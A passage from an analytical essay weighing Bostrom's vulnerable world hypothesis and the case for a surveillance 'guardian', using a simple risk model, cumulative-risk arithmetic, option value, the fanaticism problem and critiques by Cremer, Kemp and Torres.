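Humanity can't recover from extinction, but extinction is also less likely than devastation, so V has to be smaller. The table assumes that one devastating catastrophe in ten would kill everyone. Bostrom mentions, but doesn't adopt, a stricter hypothesis in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. He defines this as extinction or the permanent blighting of humanity's future, so a permanent tyranny would also count.

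| Catastrophe prevented | How long the bad guardian lasts | L | Guardian worth having if G is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devastation (V = 20%) | 30 years | 1 | 16% |
| Devastation (V = 20%) | 1,000 years | 33 | 0.5% |
| Extinction (V = 2%), not counting people who would never be born | 1,000 years | 5 | 0.3% |
| Extinction (V = 2%), counting a million years of future lives | 1,000 years | 0.0002 | Any value |
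| Extinction (V = 2%), counting a million years of future lives | 1,000,000 years | 0.2 | 8% |

The third and fourth rows describe the same events and differ only in whether it counts as a loss when people who could have existed never do. Total utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the world as possible, say it does. Torres rejects this in *A Harmful Idea* and regards the death of a best friend as entirely different from the "non-birth" of someone who never existed. On Torres's view, extinction deprives living people of their remaining 40 years or so. But the victims of a thousand-year tyranny would exist, so their losses count in full, and the tyranny comes out five times as bad as extinction.

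The table also assumes that life under the tyranny is worth living. If it were worse than not existing, even a total utilitarian would consider a tyranny that lasted for humanity's whole future worse than extinction.

### Small risks over a long time

A 0.1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1,000) over a thousand years. If the yearly risk never falls by itself, a guardian that cut it by 80 per cent, to 0.02 per cent, would reduce the thousand-year figure to 18 per cent. This is probably the best argument for accepting a guardian that seems unnecessary in any particular decade. Bostrom's 2019 paper touches on cumulative risk only in a footnote, which mentions disasters that might destroy civilization at a steady rate whatever people invent.

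But the guardian's own risk also accumulates. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt each year, that adds up to 63 per cent over a thousand years. With both dangers, people would have about a 58 per cent chance of suffering corruption first and a 12 per cent chance of suffering devastation first. The total is 70 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without a guardian, so the guardian makes things slightly worse if L equals 1.

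To do better, the guardian would need a corruption risk below 0.08 per cent a year, or less than one failure in 1,250 years. Roman dictators kept to their limits for about 300 years, which is impressive for a human institution but far short of 1,250.

The comparison changes if the outside danger shrinks as people develop defences. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years. A guardian that removes 80 per cent of it prevents 0.8 points of risk in the first year but only 0.1 points a year after six decades. If its corruption risk is still 0.1 per cent a year, the guardian does more harm than good from then on. People would then be right to abolish it, even though they were right to create it, but they might no longer be able to.

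### Why precaution doesn't settle it

Many people would rather follow a cautious rule than multiply guesses together. The best-known such rule is the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

A defender of the guardian can use the precautionary principle to argue that waiting for proof of a black ball would be reckless, but an opponent can use it to argue the same about waiting for proof that a surveillance state will become a permanent tyranny. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk.

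A stricter rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help either, because both options have the same worst outcomes. A guardian that removes only part of the risk leaves devastation possible, and a world without a guardian could still fall under a lasting tyranny. The options differ only in how likely these outcomes are, so choosing between them requires the guesses that the rule was supposed to avoid.

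### Keeping options open

A more useful idea is option value, the benefit of being able to change course after learning more. Suppose people can dismantle a guardian, and would notice and remove half the bad ones in time. G would then halve to 5 per cent. A guardian that people can switch off is also easier for its enemies to disable, so suppose r falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

| | Gain from a permanent guardian | Gain from a removable guardian |
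|---|---|---|
| V = 20% | 16 − 10 = 6 points | 12 − 5 = 7 points |
| V = 8% | 6.4 − 10 = −3.6 points | 4.8 − 5 = −0.2 points |

In this example, the removable guardian is slightly better if the world is very dangerous and much less harmful if it isn't. That is a strong reason to prefer it when nobody knows V. But the result depends on how much protection people give up. If r fell to 0.5, the removable guardian would gain only 5 points in the dangerous world.

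Option value also favours measures such as DNA screening, which a legislature can repeal, over a system that would resist repeal. But an expiry date in a law is only weak evidence that the power will end. There is better evidence when a government has already shut down part of a surveillance programme, as the United States did with its collection of telephone records.

A guardian told to keep humanity's options open would have to take a side between different ideas of a good future. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe and then take time for a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp, two scholars of existential risk, object in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that nobody can tell which futures to protect without first judging which ones are worth having. Ord, for example, warns of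 "desired dystopias", which could include a society that willingly and permanently gave up further technological progress, but some people would consider that society a success.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The model can justify almost anything if one of its numbers is large enough. In a 2013 paper that Cremer and Kemp criticize, Bostrom considers a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist in the future, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10³² lives, far more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, a tiny reduction in that risk could justify a guardian that was nearly certain to oppress everyone for a thousand years.

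Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In a related thought experiment, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for their wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that multiplying it by the tiny chance he is honest seems to favour handing over the wallet.

The same arithmetic also counts against the guardian. A one in 10²⁰ chance that it would permanently stop people from settling other planets might also mean an expected loss of 10³² future lives. The answer then depends on which improbable scenarios somebody has thought to include. Torres adds that some physicists have speculated about escaping the end of the universe by moving to another one. If that is possible at all, the number of future people could be infinite. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so the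 calculation can't rank the options.

Bostrom's case for a guardian doesn't depend on such numbers, because his threshold is well below extinction. Almost anyone would consider a 20 per cent chance of 1.23 billion deaths an emergency. The problem arises for people who think V is tiny but still want a guardian because the future could be so large.

Cremer and Kemp accept that there are good reasons to defend fanaticism, but suggest a practical limit, such as acting only on dangers that pass a plausibility test. The limit would be hard to set. A one in a million yearly chance of killing 1.23 billion people amounts to 1,230 expected deaths a year, more than airline crashes cause in most years, even though the chance sounds negligible. Governments think airline deaths are worth preventing, but they don't watch everyone to prevent them.

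### Who gets to choose the numbers?

Two people who agree on V, r and G can still disagree about whether to accept the guardian, because they may differ on how bad a bad guardian would be. That is a question of values, so no expert can settle it. In the first example, someone who thinks a bad guardian is as bad as devastation compares 16 with 10 and accepts the guardian, while someone who thinks it is twice as bad compares 16 with 20 and rejects it.

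Cremer and Kemp think a small group has been settling such questions for everyone else. They say a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. It combines the hope of enhancing human beings through technology, the total utilitarian view of value, and the belief that effects on the far future matter most. They argue that few people hold all three views, but those who do have rich supporters and growing influence on governments.

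Cremer and Kemp fear that talk of extinction will encourage a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by taking emergency powers and avoiding scrutiny. Their main example is nuclear weapons. The danger of sudden war led the United States to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack, and to expand military secrecy enormously. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". Cremer and Kemp doubt that the secrecy did much to stop the bomb from spreading, but they think it weakened democratic control.

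In the model's terms, they claim that G is higher and r lower than the guardian's supporters assume. They also point out that powerful states, military industries and large technology companies create many of the worst dangers and would probably run the surveillance too. A guardian controlled by these groups could stop lone attackers while the groups went on building the most dangerous weapons, in which case it would remove much less of V.

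Cremer and Kemp think V may be lower than Bostrom's hypothesis suggests, because governments can sometimes abandon a dangerous technology. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp say the ban seems to have curtailed further research. But weather control was probably never a very effective weapon, which would have made it easier to give up.

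Defenders of Bostrom reply that Cremer and Kemp misrepresent him. Cremer and Kemp write that his paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance", but his argument is conditional and gives only a reason that other considerations could outweigh. The defenders are right about what he concluded. Their reply also weakens Cremer and Kemp's objection that milder policies might be enough, because Bostrom recommends such surveillance only against weapons that would devastate civilization by default. To show that surveillance is unnecessary, Cremer and Kemp would need to show that such a weapon is impossible or that something else could stop it.

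A conditional argument can be dangerous if a government gets to announce that the condition has been met. Cremer and Kemp note that "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and that a popular version was aimed at readers who might be able to influence policing or global governance. Such readers might remember the panopticon better than the qualifications attached to it.

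Their remedy is to have assemblies of ordinary citizens deliberate on proposals for reducing existential risk before approving them. They expect such groups to refuse extreme sacrifices, since the members would have to make those sacrifices themselves. They also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war.

Elections alone don't guarantee such restraint. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act, one of Cremer and Kemp's examples of excessive emergency powers, by 98 votes to 1. Deliberation might do better, but it takes time and openness, and a sudden danger from a weapon whose recipe must stay secret might allow neither. Citizens could still do the most important part beforehand, because they can decide how much risk of tyranny they would accept, and who should be able to shut the guardian down, without knowing how to build the weapon. Their consent would not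 bind people born later, though, so later assemblies would need the power to change the decision.

### Torres on both sides

Torres has argued on both sides of this question. In the 2019 chapter, Torres called for a supersingleton and doubted that states could do enough by becoming a little "less liberal" and watching their citizens more closely. The supersingleton would instead rest on a "post-singularity social contract". In the model, this position corresponds to a very high V, a low r for surveillance by states, and a G close to zero for the superintelligence, because Torres required it to be friendly.

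By 2021 Torres had become a fierce critic of longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. Torres's 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, calls the movement "a disturbing secular religion" that justifies what elites already want. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres attacks Bostrom's vulnerable world paper for its "apparent endorsement of mass global, invasive surveillance", and Bostrom's other work for endorsing pre-emptive violence.

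That essay is a reply to Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, who had accused Torres of quoting selectively and of treating academic philosophy as direct policy advice. Torres argues that people who study existential risk openly want to change the world and have influenced some of its most powerful people. This fairly answers the second charge but not the first, because an author's influence doesn't remove the qualifications from what he wrote.

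In an interview with the magazine Farsight, Torres compares longtermism to Nazism, with its promised thousand-year Reich, and to the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which Torres says killed more than 30 million people. Torres argues that a promise of paradise can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. These movements show that utopian hopes can lead to mass killing, but preventing the deaths of a billion people isn't a utopian goal. The comparison better fits an AI guardian that is also meant to abolish disease and death, as Goertzel's is, because its makers could cite those benefits to excuse great harm along the way.

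Torres's later criticism gives reasons to think G is high, especially if the guardian's makers believe that the whole future depends on them, but it doesn't show that V is low. If Torres was right in 2019 that states are losing the ability to stop small groups from causing mass destruction, that danger remains even if the people who warn about it behave badly.
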